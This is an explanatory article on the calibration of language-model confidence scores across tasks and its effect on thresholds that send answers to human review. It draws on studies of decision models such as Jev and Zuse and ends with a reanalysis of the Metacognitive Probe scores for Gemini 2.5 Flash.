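# Calibration of language models across tasks, and the use of confidence thresholds to send answers to human review

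## What calibration is and how a confidence threshold uses it

Calibration is the match between the confidence attached to a model's answers and the share of those answers that are correct. Confidence is a number from 0 to 1, given as the probability that an answer is correct. If a language model gives a thousand answers at confidence 0.9 and about 900 are right, it is calibrated at that level. Calibration matters when software acts on answers whose confidence meets a threshold and sends the rest to a person. Such a system often handles several tasks, such as sorting invoices and answering quiz questions. A task here is a kind of request that the deployer can recognise before seeing whether the answer is right. A single threshold for all tasks works as intended only if a given confidence corresponds to the same chance of being right on each.

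In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested systems that use a confidence threshold. They gave an OpenAI model the message "hey siri what's the time" and a list of 59 possible intents, and asked it what the user wanted. The model assigned a probability of 0.98 to the correct intent, a query about the time. With a threshold of 0.9, the software would answer without human review. For the Swahili version of the message, the model chose the same correct intent with a probability of only 0.52, so the same threshold would send it to a person, who would spend time confirming a correct answer.

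A confidence gate accepts an answer if the model's confidence is at or above a threshold and sends it to human review otherwise. Without a gate, a deployer can either act on every answer, including the wrong ones, or have people check every answer, which limits the number of requests to what they can read. With a gate, people check only some of the answers, and how well this works depends on the confidence score it uses.

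### Where the confidence comes from

Ordinary text generation does not produce a confidence score for an answer. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each token given the ones before it. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) point out in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* that none of these probabilities is the probability that the whole answer is correct. Builders therefore obtain confidence scores in other ways.

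The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask a model for one. A prompt can request a score along with the answer, or a second call can ask a model to judge the first call's answer. These scores tend to be coarse, which leaves few places to set a threshold. When Alves and Vermeersch had a small open model, gemma-2-2b-it, score 10,705 of its own answers, the scores written with the answers took only 8 distinct values, and those from a separate judging call took only 13.

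Token probabilities vary more finely. The usual score is the average log-probability of an answer's $T$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

A score averaged from token probabilities measures how predictable the wording was, which is related to correctness but distinct from it. A correct answer that could be phrased in ten ways may score low whichever one the model uses. The score also depends on which tokens are averaged. In Alves and Vermeersch's test, the score ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well when it was averaged over the answer alone, with an AUROC of 0.80 (explained below; 0.5 is chance). The AUROC fell to 0.64 when the score was averaged over everything the model wrote, including formatting and a longer explanation. Some commercial services do not return token probabilities.

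A third approach is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, either word for word or after grouping them by meaning. Eight matching answers out of ten would give a confidence of 0.8. Each repetition takes more compute, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will get a high confidence score for a wrong answer.

Developers with access to a model's internal states can train a classifier on them. Alves and Vermeersch used the 2,304 numbers in the model's final-layer state at the end of an answer. Their classifier passes a weighted sum of these numbers through a sigmoid function to predict whether the answer is correct. Fitting its 2,305 parameters took under two minutes once the states were stored, but required about 75,000 answers already marked right or wrong. For closed models, they trained a substitute that reads only the text of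 the context, question and answer.

### Decision models

The remaining source of confidence is the decision model, a kind of product that appeared in 2026. It returns a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of writing text, so every answer comes with a confidence. The first was Jev, which the San Francisco laboratory TypeSafe AI released in early access on 15 September 2026, according to *What Is Jev AI?*, a guide by PromptQL, a vendor that integrates the model.

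A developer sends Jev a "state", which is the data relevant to a case, and one or more questions about it. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* lists three types of question. A Choice question picks one option from a list, a Score question rates the state on a rubric, and a Noul question returns a number from 0 to 1 for whether a statement is true. The company advises developers to ask only for judgements that a knowledgeable person could make in a few seconds, and to split harder questions into parts. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* describes a typical use in which software sends Jev a customer's recent transactions and last message, asks whether the customer wants a refund, and moves to the next step if the confidence is above a threshold such as 85%.

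TypeSafe has not disclosed how Jev computes its probabilities. Imam (2026), in *Zuse*, describes the method in a competing family of models that he built. An existing language model reads the state, the question and the options, and a small added component gives each of the $K$ options a score $z_k$. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

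The temperature, $T$, is a single number that the builder fits on labelled examples. Suppose three options score 3, 1 and 0. The top option gets a probability of 0.84 at $T=1$ and 0.63 at $T=2$, so the same answer passes a threshold of 0.8 only at $T=1$. The probabilities always sum to 1 over the options supplied, so a request that fits none of them can still produce a high probability for one, unless the developer includes a "none of these" option.

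OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity have since released interfaces of the same type, with differences that affect a gate. OpenAI's Decisions API, a public beta, ran gpt-6-luna when Yao and colleagues tested it. It returned probabilities rounded to two decimals and a model name without a version, so a deployer cannot tell from the name whether the model has changed since a threshold was tested. Microsoft-Decision-1 and Perplexity Decider, which they reached through the model marketplace OpenRouter, returned full-precision probabilities and the name of a fixed version in each response. Microsoft's model is meant for routing, classification, prioritisation, verification and workflow control, as Smith (2026) reports in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*. These interfaces also return a separate "confidence" field beside the option probabilities, so a builder has to know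 which of the two numbers a threshold refers to. Yao and colleagues gated on the probability of the top option.

TypeSafe calls its training method "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" on its home page, and its marketing promises calibrated probabilities with all answers. This is a vendor's claim about its own model, and PromptQL advises customers to confirm it on their own data. Customers also have to handle thresholds, review queues and records of decisions in their own software.

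### Measuring calibration

To check such a claim, one needs a set of answers that somebody has marked right or wrong. Write $c$ for the confidence of an answer and $y$ for its outcome, 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. A model is calibrated on that kind of data if, for every value of $c$,

$$P(y=1 \mid \text{confidence}=c) = c$$

A reliability diagram groups answers into bins by confidence, often ten or fifteen of equal width, and plots the accuracy of each bin against its mean confidence. Calibrated answers fall on the diagonal, and overconfident ones fall below it. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) reports results for Jev on a public dataset with 77 possible intents. Answers at confidence 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, close to the diagonal, but those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time, about 20 points below it.

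Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. With $N$ answers in $M$ bins, where bin $m$ holds $n_m$ answers of accuracy $a_m$ and mean confidence $\bar c_m$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert a_m-\bar c_m\rvert$$

The best possible ECE is zero. ECE uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The confidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole set, does distinguish them, and a positive value means overconfidence. However, overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another, so a gap of zero does not establish calibration.

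All these figures describe a model on a particular body of data. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, therefore argues that Jev can't be guaranteed to be calibrated for every customer. Two companies that send Jev the same email and the same question about spam get the same probability, even if the emails scored 0.7 are mostly spam at one company and mostly harmless at the other. In that case, the probability can't be right for both. Jev may still be calibrated for a particular customer, but only labelled answers from that customer's own requests can show whether it is.

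### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A gate also needs confidence to differ between right and wrong answers, and ECE does not measure that. The Brier score takes in both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Some papers, including Imam's, report a multi-class version that compares the probabilities assigned to all the options against the right answer. Its values are not comparable with those from the formula above.

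In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the score splits into three terms. Group the answers by confidence, so that group $k$ holds $n_k$ answers at confidence $c_k$ with accuracy $a_k$, and let $\bar a$ be the accuracy over all answers. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

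Reliability is a squared form of calibration error and should be small. Resolution is how much the groups' accuracies vary around the overall accuracy, and should be large. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right, so changing the confidence scores does not affect it. The split is exact when every answer in a group has the same confidence, and approximate when the groups are bins.

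The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures only how confidence scores rank answers. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Halving every confidence score from a well-calibrated model would make the model underconfident without changing its AUROC.

### What the gate does with the number

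Two quantities describe a gate at threshold $t$. Coverage is the share of requests it accepts without review, and selective error is the error rate among the answers it accepts. If confidence is calibrated, the expected selective error equals 1 minus the mean confidence of the accepted answers. Every accepted answer has a confidence of at least $t$, so the expected selective error is at most $1-t$. A builder can therefore set a threshold of 0.9 without tuning and expect at most one error in ten accepted answers, usually fewer.

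Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them with confidence 0.95 and 40 with confidence 0.70. In the first group 57 are right, and in the second 28 are right. Accuracy matches confidence in both groups, so ECE is 0. Overall accuracy is 85%, so the uncertainty term is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. Resolution is 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.015, and the Brier score is 0 − 0.015 + 0.1275 = 0.1125.

A threshold of 0.8 accepts the group of 60, so coverage is 60%. Of these accepted answers, 3 are wrong, a selective error of 5%. Reviewers receive the other 40 answers, which include 12 of the 15 errors, but they also spend time checking 28 correct answers. The share of all answers that are correct but sent to review equals accuracy − coverage × (1 − selective error), which here is 0.85 − 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.28. A deployer will already have the figures needed to calculate it.

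If the same 100 answers all had a confidence of 0.85, the model would still be perfectly calibrated, because 85% of them are correct, and ECE would still be 0. But a gate at 0.8 would accept all 100 answers, including the 15 errors, and a gate at 0.9 would accept none. No threshold could separate the correct answers from the errors, because every answer has the same confidence and resolution is therefore zero.

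Conversely, confidence scores can be badly wrong without changing the ranking of the answers. If we replace 0.95 with 0.60 and 0.70 with 0.30, no answer passes the gate at 0.8, but a gate at 0.5 would split the answers exactly as the original one did.

| | 0.95 and 0.70 | All at 0.85 | 0.60 and 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Reliability term | 0 | 0 | 0.1375 |
| Resolution | 0.015 | 0 | 0.015 |
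| Brier score | 0.1125 | 0.1275 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Coverage at 0.8 | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Selective error at 0.8 | 5% | 15% | none accepted |
| Errors reaching reviewers, of 15 | 12 | 0 | 15 |

Real scores can also be well calibrated but poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Alves and Vermeersch ran Laya, an open-weight decision model, on the answers of their small language model and compared it with the classifier they had trained on hidden states. Laya was much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.07 against the classifier's 0.22, but its resolution was less than half as large, at 0.029 against 0.064. They then set a threshold for each so that at least 95% of accepted answers were right. Laya's threshold accepted 0.2% of the answers, and the classifier's accepted 62.1%. The small language model's scores for its own answers, obtained by prompting, also had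 a low ECE and little resolution. The comparison favours the classifier, which had learned from answers to the same kind of question, while Laya ran as released. Nearly all the questions also came from one reading-comprehension dataset. The result is therefore poor evidence about decision models in general, but it clearly shows that the score with the lower ECE can be the less useful one.

The classifier reached its 95% at a threshold of 0.53. Someone who read 0.53 as a probability would have expected a much lower figure, and would probably have set the threshold much higher and sent many good answers to review. This mismatch does little harm on a single task with enough labelled answers, because the builder can test different thresholds and choose the right one. The gate then depends only on how well the scores rank the answers. Calibration becomes essential when someone chooses 0.9 because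 they read it as a 90% chance of being correct, or when one threshold is used for tasks on which nobody has checked it.

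## How a model can be calibrated overall and miscalibrated on every task

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers on each of two tasks, all at confidence 0.9, and gets 980 right on task A and 820 right on task B. Across both tasks, 1,800 of the 2,000 answers are right, or 90%, so the overall ECE is 0. But the model is underconfident by 0.08 on task A and overconfident by 0.08 on task B. A gate at 0.9 accepts all 2,000 answers with a selective error of 10%, as the threshold suggests, although the error rate is 2% on task A and 18% on task B.

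### Four claims about calibration and tasks

The phrase "calibrated across tasks" can stand for four different claims, and the two-task example satisfies only one of them.

| Claim | What has to hold | In the two-task example |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled calibration | Among all answers at confidence $c$, a share $c$ is correct | Holds |
| Cross-task calibration | The same is true on each task separately | Off by 0.08 on both tasks |
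| Matching means | On each task, mean confidence equals accuracy | Off by 0.08 on both tasks |
| Transfer | A threshold or correction fitted on one task works on another | A threshold of 0.9 gives 2% errors on A and 18% on B |

One identity connects them. For any confidence $c$, the accuracy of the pooled answers is a weighted average of the accuracies on the individual tasks $t$:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid c)=\sum_{t}P(t\mid c)\,P(\text{correct}\mid c,t)$$

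The weight $P(t\mid c)$ is the share of answers at confidence $c$ that come from task $t$. In the example, the sum is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.90.

Under cross-task calibration, every accuracy in the sum equals $c$. The weights add up to 1, so the pooled accuracy is also $c$, whatever the mix of tasks. Cross-task calibration also implies matching means, because if accuracy equals confidence at every level within a task, the two are also equal on average for that task. The example shows that pooled calibration guarantees neither cross-task calibration nor matching means.

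A mean prediction that matches the mean outcome does not guarantee calibration either. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), which studies predictions about groups of people, gives a simple example. Every member of a group has a one-in-two chance of some outcome, and a predictor assigns a probability of 1 to half the members and 0 to the rest. The mean prediction of 0.5 is correct for the group, but each individual prediction is off by 0.5.

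A model can be calibrated on the pooled answers, with mean confidence equal to accuracy on each task, and still lack cross-task calibration. Suppose tasks C and D are the same size, and each has half its answers at 0.9 confidence and half at 0.7. On task C the model gets 100% right at 0.9 and 60% at 0.7, and on task D it gets 80% right at both levels. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.8 on each task, and the pooled accuracy is 90% at 0.9 and 70% at 0.7. If answers at 0.9 were accepted without human review, none of the accepted answers would be wrong on task C, but 20% would be wrong on task D.

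Comparing mean confidence with accuracy on a single task still shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident on that task. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models tended to be overconfident on logical reasoning and on detecting hallucinations, but they were underconfident on one easy set of questions, with a mean stated confidence of 80.5% and an accuracy of 92.0%. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) applies this comparison, which robotics researchers call "calibration-in-the-large", to models that control robots. It finds that calibration error is lower in settings where the robots succeed more often, and that a smaller gap between mean confidence and success rate explains only part of this difference.

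A correction learned on one task transfers to another if accuracy at each confidence is the same on both, even if that accuracy does not equal the confidence. For example, if a model is miscalibrated on two tasks but is right 80% of the time at confidence 0.9 on both, a builder who learns on one task to read 0.9 as 0.8 can do the same on the other. If accuracy at each confidence is the same on all tasks and the model also has pooled calibration, it has cross-task calibration too, because the pooled accuracy at each confidence is an average of the tasks' accuracies and so equals each of them.

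Cross-task calibration keeps the expected selective error at or below $1-t$ on every task for a threshold $t$, but the error rate can still vary below that limit when the threshold is transferred between tasks. If a well-calibrated task has 80 answers at confidence 0.99 and 20 at 0.8, a threshold of 0.8 accepts them all, with an error rate of 4.8%. On a second well-calibrated task with all its answers at 0.8, the same threshold gives an error rate of 20%.

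*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tests small models that state their confidence in words. It takes thresholds meant to keep errors within 20% on ARC, a set of science exam questions, and applies them to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Every model's error rate exceeded 20%, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Calibrating each task separately cut the excess for Gemma3-12B from 12.6 points to 0.9. For Llama3.1-8B, the excess stayed near 30 points because the model's confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, which rescaling cannot fix.

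Ranking right answers above wrong ones within each task does not establish any of the four claims. Suppose that on the first task all right answers have confidence 0.6 and all wrong ones 0.5, while on the second the right answers have 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.7. AUROC is a perfect 1 on both tasks. But a threshold of 0.55, which separates right answers from wrong ones on the first task, accepts every wrong answer on the second.

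### When the mix of requests changes

If a model is calibrated overall because opposite errors on different tasks cancel out, it stays calibrated only while the mix of tasks stays the same. In the two-task example, the overall error rate changes with task B's share of the traffic, even though the model gives the same answers with the same confidence.

| Share of task B | Errors among accepted answers | Pooled ECE | ECE on each task |
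|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.2% | 0.048 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 10.0% | 0 | 0.08 |
| 80% | 14.8% | 0.048 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 18.0% | 0.08 | 0.08 |

If task B grows from half of the traffic to 80%, the error rate rises from 10% to 14.8%. A deployer who monitors only the total might conclude that the vendor had changed the model. Refitting the confidence on the new mix, so that 0.9 becomes 0.852, would bring the pooled ECE back to 0, but it would leave task A underconfident by 0.128, which is worse than before, and task B still overconfident by 0.032. A deployer who knew the model's accuracy on each task could have calculated the error rate for any mix in advance.

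The weights in the identity are shares of the answers at a given confidence, which can differ greatly from shares of traffic. Suppose one task supplies a tenth of all requests and always gets a confidence of 0.95, while the remaining requests get 0.95 only 5% of the time. Out of every 100 requests, the small task contributes 10 answers at that confidence and the rest contribute 4.5, so the small task makes up 69% of those answers. A task with little traffic can therefore determine the error rate at the confidence levels that pass a gate.

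### Opposite errors and large tasks

Calibration error can be low when tasks are pooled because errors in opposite directions cancel, as in the two-task example, or because a large task outweighs the rest. Comparing three averages shows how much each effect contributes.

Let task $t$ have $N_t$ of the $N$ answers and a calibration error $\text{ECE}_t$, and use the same confidence bins for every task. Then

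$$\text{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} \;\le\; \sum_t \frac{N_t}{N}\,\text{ECE}_t$$

Within a pooled bin, overconfidence on one task offsets underconfidence on another before ECE takes the absolute value. Computing ECE separately for each task and averaging the results, weighted by task size, keeps errors on different tasks from cancelling. The difference between that average and the pooled ECE therefore measures the cancellation. Comparing the weighted average with an unweighted one, in which every task counts equally, shows how much the large tasks dominate it.

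In the largest public test of Jev, the low overall calibration error comes mainly from a few large tasks. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) tests the model on 37 datasets, 22 of which involve choosing from a list of options. The pooled ECE for those 22 is 0.028, over 279,925 answers. Three datasets supply 63% of the answers, and the model is well calibrated on all three. When each dataset counts equally, the mean ECE is 0.061. The worst ECE, 0.279, is for naming the emotion in a short text. That dataset has only 2,000 answers, or 0.7% of the total, so it adds just 0.002 to an average weighted by answers.

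Deußer and colleagues also list each dataset's size and error, which give a weighted average error of 0.033. Dataset size therefore accounts for most of the difference between 0.061 and 0.028, and cancellation for only the last 0.005. Little could cancel because Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets. The imbalance in size is more extreme in Alves and Vermeersch's data, 98.5% of which came from one reading-comprehension set. An unweighted average removes the effect of size, but it still reduces results that may differ widely to a single number.

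*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) describes a case of cancellation. Rafe and Das tested decision models on four tasks from social-science research, including predicting whether an online discussion will turn into a personal attack and judging how polite a request is. After fitting a temperature for each task, they found that the decision models had an ECE of 0.026 to 0.038 with the four tasks pooled, and 0.031 to 0.105 on single tasks. Jev's pooled ECE of 0.038 was lower than its ECE on any single task.

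Rafe and Das attribute the difference to overconfidence on some tasks offsetting underconfidence on others, but small samples probably account for much of it. They sorted about 500 answers per task into ten bins of 50. With so few answers per bin, a perfectly calibrated model that is right a little over half the time would show an ECE between 0.05 and 0.06 by chance. With four times as many answers, the ECE would be just under 0.03. Many of the single-task errors are therefore no larger than chance would produce, and only the largest are good evidence of miscalibration.

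### The Zuse results

Imam's study of his Zuse models gives stronger evidence of cancellation, because it reports the direction of the errors and uses more data. The largest model, Zuse-27B, answered 20,044 questions from 11 sources in 27 European languages. The sources include reading comprehension, news topics, banking requests, Swiss court rulings, a Norwegian quiz and judgements of whether a sentence is grammatical. Imam says that none of them was in the training data. The model got 87.5% of the answers right, and its pooled ECE was 0.016, low enough that most builders would think they could rely on its probabilities.

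The average ECE across sources, weighted by the number of questions, is 0.035, more than twice the pooled ECE of 0.016. It ranges from 0.007 on the best source to 0.091 on the Norwegian quiz, with 0.082 on grammar and 0.079 on a translated version of MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Sources are weighted by size in both calculations, so the difference comes from errors that cancel across sources when pooled, rather than from one large source.

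Zuse-27B's confidence gap runs from −0.071 on one source to +0.091 on another. The model is overconfident on the quiz and the exam questions, which test knowledge, and underconfident on grammar. The two smaller Zuse models err in the same directions, and the gap reaches +0.144 for the smallest. Low accuracy does not explain the pattern, because Zuse-27B is about equally accurate on the quiz (75.9%) and grammar (72.6%), even though its confidence errs in opposite directions on them.

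A single correction therefore cannot suit all the sources. Imam fitted one temperature on development data, and it reduced the error of Zuse-27B on 7 of the 11 sources. The best temperature for each source would range from about 0.25 to 2.5. In the earlier example of three options scored 3, 1 and 0, these two temperatures would give the top option probabilities of 0.9997 and 0.57. The model needs a higher temperature on tasks where it is overconfident and a lower one where it is underconfident, so any value in between leaves some error on both.

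Language made much less difference than task. Two of the sources, reading comprehension and topic classification, contain the same items in 26 of the languages, so languages can be compared on identical questions. With 400 items per language, the confidence gap of Zuse-27B had a standard deviation of 0.015 across languages. Sampling noise alone would produce about 0.014. ECE for a single language reached 0.067 in the full suite, but this was largely because some languages had more of the difficult tasks. The Nordic languages, for example, had the grammar and quiz questions.

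The study has several weaknesses. Imam trained almost every model only once, so he has little evidence of how much the results would vary between training runs. He also used the 11-source suite to choose between models and diagnose their errors, and scores on data used that way tend to be too good. He founded Bineric AI, which sells Zuse. He has not released the training data or the sampled questions, so nobody outside the company can repeat the main measurement.

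These weaknesses cast more doubt on the low pooled error than on the differences between tasks. A seller has no obvious reason to exaggerate his own product's miscalibration, and Imam found larger errors in two tests he ran after settling on the final models. In the first, the mean ECE on 14 other public datasets was 0.100. In the second, Zuse-27B had to use a tool, answer directly, ask for more information or decline, and it was right 57.5% of the time with a mean confidence of 72.9%.

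Independent tests of other models also find large differences between tasks. Rafe and Das measured an ECE for Jev of about 0.03 both on workflow decisions and on sorting requests into 150 intents, but 0.365 on predicting which discussions would end in an attack. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) compares Jev with several other systems that had no training on the tasks. All of them had an ECE of 0.020 or less on the intent data and between 0.214 and 0.340 on HateXplain, a dataset for detecting hate speech. Calibration varied more between tasks than between types of system. Jev gave 45.5% of the HateXplain examples a confidence of 0.9 or more, but only 67.4% of those were right. If a deployer had tested a threshold of 0.9 on intents and then used it for hate speech, about a third of the accepted answers would have been wrong.

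### How finely to divide tasks

Pooling can also hide miscalibration within a single task. Jev has an ECE of only 0.015 on Belebele, one of the three large datasets in the test by Deußer and colleagues. But that figure pools 122 language varieties, and Jev's accuracy ranges from 97.2% in English to 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde. The low overall error does not show that Jev's confidence is right in each language. Imam's finding that language matters little applies to the European languages for which he built his models. Zuse-27B's reading accuracy falls from 85.1% to 60.5% in languages outside those documented for its base model, and a builder would have to check calibration again in those languages.

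Calibration can also differ between tasks because they have different numbers of options. Kev-9B, an open decision model, comes with a fixed temperature of 2.30, which its developer fitted on questions with few options. Rafe and Das tested it on a choice among 150 intents and got an ECE of 0.377, compared with 0.051 when they set the temperature to 1. A temperature as high as 2.30 can shift much of the top option's probability to the other 149.

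Calibration also depends on the form of the question. When Deußer and colleagues asked Jev a single yes-or-no question about a text, its mean probability of "yes" was 0.465 and the true rate was 0.518. When they asked for many labels at once, such as which of 28 emotions a comment expresses, the mean probability was 0.209 and the true rate was only 0.041. Most of those labels are rare, and Jev answers each question without regard to the others. A deployer who treats all yes-or-no questions as one task would therefore mix slight underestimates with large overestimates.

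Calibration depends on the model as well as the task. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, a single temperature for all models and tasks gives a mean ECE of 0.157. A temperature for each task, shared by all the models, lowers it only to 0.155, while one for each combination of model and task lowers it to 0.072. The three Zuse models did err in the same direction, but they come from one developer and one training method. If another vendor's model is overconfident on quizzes, that is a reason to check one's own model but not enough to justify correcting it.

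Errors may also be confined to a few combinations of agent and predicted outcome. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examines a program that estimates from a coding agent's first steps whether it will succeed or fail, and stops the run once either estimate reaches 0.95. Cao tested it on agents absent from its training data. Estimates of success were about equally well calibrated for most agents, with a median difference of 0.018 between two agents. But estimates of success were too high by a median of 0.138 for gpt-5-mini, and estimates of failure were too high by 0.111 for claude-opus-4.6. Both errors persisted across different training agents and coding problems, but Cao could not confirm them on a second benchmark.

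These cases favour dividing requests into small groups, but two things limit how small the groups can be. Groups, like tasks, must be identifiable before the answers are checked. Any model is overconfident on the group "answers that turned out wrong", but a gate can't use that fact because it can't identify those answers in advance. Each group also needs enough labelled answers to distinguish miscalibration from chance. Calibration on every possible subset would amount to a perfect prediction for each request, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that no method can learn this from a small sample.

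They propose a requirement between these extremes, called multicalibration. It applies to a collection of groups that can be identified from the available data. A predictor is calibrated on a group $S$ to within a tolerance $\alpha$ if, among the members of $S$ that receive a prediction $v$, the true rate is within $\alpha$ of $v$. The definition allows exceptions for at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the group. A predictor is multicalibrated on the collection if it meets this condition on every group.

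The groups may overlap. A Norwegian invoice from a particular customer belongs to the group of invoices, to the group of Norwegian documents and to that customer's group, and multicalibration on those three groups requires the confidence to be right on each of them. Checking tasks and languages separately does not cover their combinations, as a variation on the two-task example shows. Suppose all answers have a confidence of 0.9 and the four combinations are equally common:

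| Accuracy at confidence 0.9 | English | Norwegian | Both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 98% | 82% | 90% |
| Quiz questions | 82% | 98% | 90% |
| Both tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Each task and each language looks perfectly calibrated on its own, but every combination of task and language is off by 0.08. A builder who needs calibrated confidence on Norwegian invoices has to include them in the collection as a separate group.

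Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that an algorithm can adjust any existing predictor until it is multicalibrated, with almost no loss of accuracy. If the smallest group makes up a share $\gamma$ of the population and the collection $\mathcal{C}$ contains $|\mathcal{C}|$ groups, the number of labelled examples that suffices grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\log|\mathcal{C}|}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}$$

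By this formula, smaller groups and tighter tolerances raise the number of labeled answers required far more than additional groups do. Going from 10 groups to 100 only doubles the number, while halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by 2.8 and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45. The formula is an upper limit for one algorithm, so a builder can't use it to decide how many answers to label. The guarantee also does not cover any group smaller than $\gamma$, such as a kind of request that arrives only a few times a month.

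## The 47-point gap reported for Gemini 2.5 Flash

Averaging scores over several tests can hide differences between them, just as pooling answers can. In May 2026 Oliveira published the Metacognitive Probe, five tests of how language models judge their own answers and other people's claims. Of the eight models tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score on one test of confidence, 88 out of 100, and the lowest on another, 41. Oliveira concluded that good calibration within a task does not imply good calibration across tasks, and that a composite score hides the difference.

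The general conclusion is right, but the 47-point gap is poor evidence for it. The two scores measure different quantities, grading mistakes lowered one of them to 41, and the test meant to compare tasks contains only one task, a trivia quiz.

### What the two tests measure

Flash did best on a test with 24 questions. The model rates its confidence in each answer from 1 to 10, and the scorer calculates the Pearson correlation $r$ between confidence and correctness. The score is $50(1+r)$, so a model whose confidence is uncorrelated with correctness gets 50.

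Like AUROC, this correlation shows whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones, not whether it matches accuracy. A model that reports a confidence of 10 on every right answer and 9 on every wrong one has a correlation of 1 and scores 100, even if half its answers are wrong. Oliveira acknowledges that the test measures something closer to resolution than to calibration, and chose it because 24 answers are too few to calculate ECE.

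The other test consists of 12 trivia questions, such as the year of Gauss's birth and the atomic number of tungsten. Here the model states its confidence from 0 to 100. The scorer turns the Brier score into a number that rises with quality:

$$B = 100\left(1-\frac{1}{12}\sum_{i=1}^{12}(c_i-y_i)^2\right)$$

It then subtracts two penalties for confidence that varies too little. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the 12 confidence values, $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest, and $s_0$ and $R_0$ are thresholds, the final score is

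$$B-20\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{s}{s_0}\right)-10\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{R}{R_0}\right)$$

with a minimum of 0. A model that gives every answer the same confidence loses the full 30 points. Oliveira keeps the thresholds out of the paper so that developers cannot tune their models to them.

Oliveira includes the penalties because a gate's fixed cut-off cannot separate answers that all have the same confidence. But the penalties also make the score a poor measure of calibration. A model that answered all 12 questions correctly at a confidence of 100 would be perfectly calibrated on them and leave a reviewer nothing to correct, yet it would score 70, one point below GLM-5.

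### The claim about a gate at 80

Flash gave a confidence of 100 to 11 of its 12 trivia answers and 95 to the other. The automatic grader marked 8 answers right and 4 wrong, and all 4 wrong ones had a confidence of 100. Oliveira describes a company that sends answers with a confidence below 80 to a human reviewer, and points out that the reviewer would see none of Flash's errors.

That is true for these 12 answers. The gate would have 100% coverage and a selective error of 33%. A higher threshold would not help, because the only answer it could send to review is the one with a confidence of 95, which was right.

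Oliveira contrasts Flash with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 88 on the trivia test. Sonnet's mean confidence was about 92 on right answers and 79 on wrong ones. Oliveira expects the same gate to work properly for Sonnet, but these averages do not establish that it would. Sonnet gave at most two wrong answers, because three at that mean confidence would have limited its score to 85. It could have given one at 98 confidence and the other at 60, in which case the gate would have missed half the errors. The claim that the gate fails for Flash but works for Sonnet therefore depends on a handful of answers.

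### Recalculating the trivia scores

Oliveira published the formula and all of Flash's trivia answers, so readers can check the score. The calculations below are not Oliveira's.

Each wrong answer at a confidence of 100 adds 1 to the sum of squared differences, and the right answer at 95 adds 0.0025. The sum is 4.0025, which gives Flash 66.6 points before penalties. Oliveira states 60, but the final score of 41 is consistent with 66.6 if the thresholds are 10 for the standard deviation and 50 for the range, the middle values of those Oliveira plans to use in the next round. The penalties then total 26.1, which gives a final score of 40.5 when subtracted from 66.6 and 34 when subtracted from 60.

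Two of the four answers marked wrong were right. Flash's answer on the 1998 Nobel Prize in Physics listed all three winners, but it had "Robert B. Laughlin" where the answer key had "Robert Laughlin". Its answer for NATO's first secretary-general was "Lord Ismay", and the key had "Hastings Ismay". Oliveira notes both as matching failures but still counts them as wrong. Counting them as right raises Flash's score before penalties to 83.3, less than 5 points below Sonnet's 88, although a fair comparison would require regrading Sonnet's answers too.

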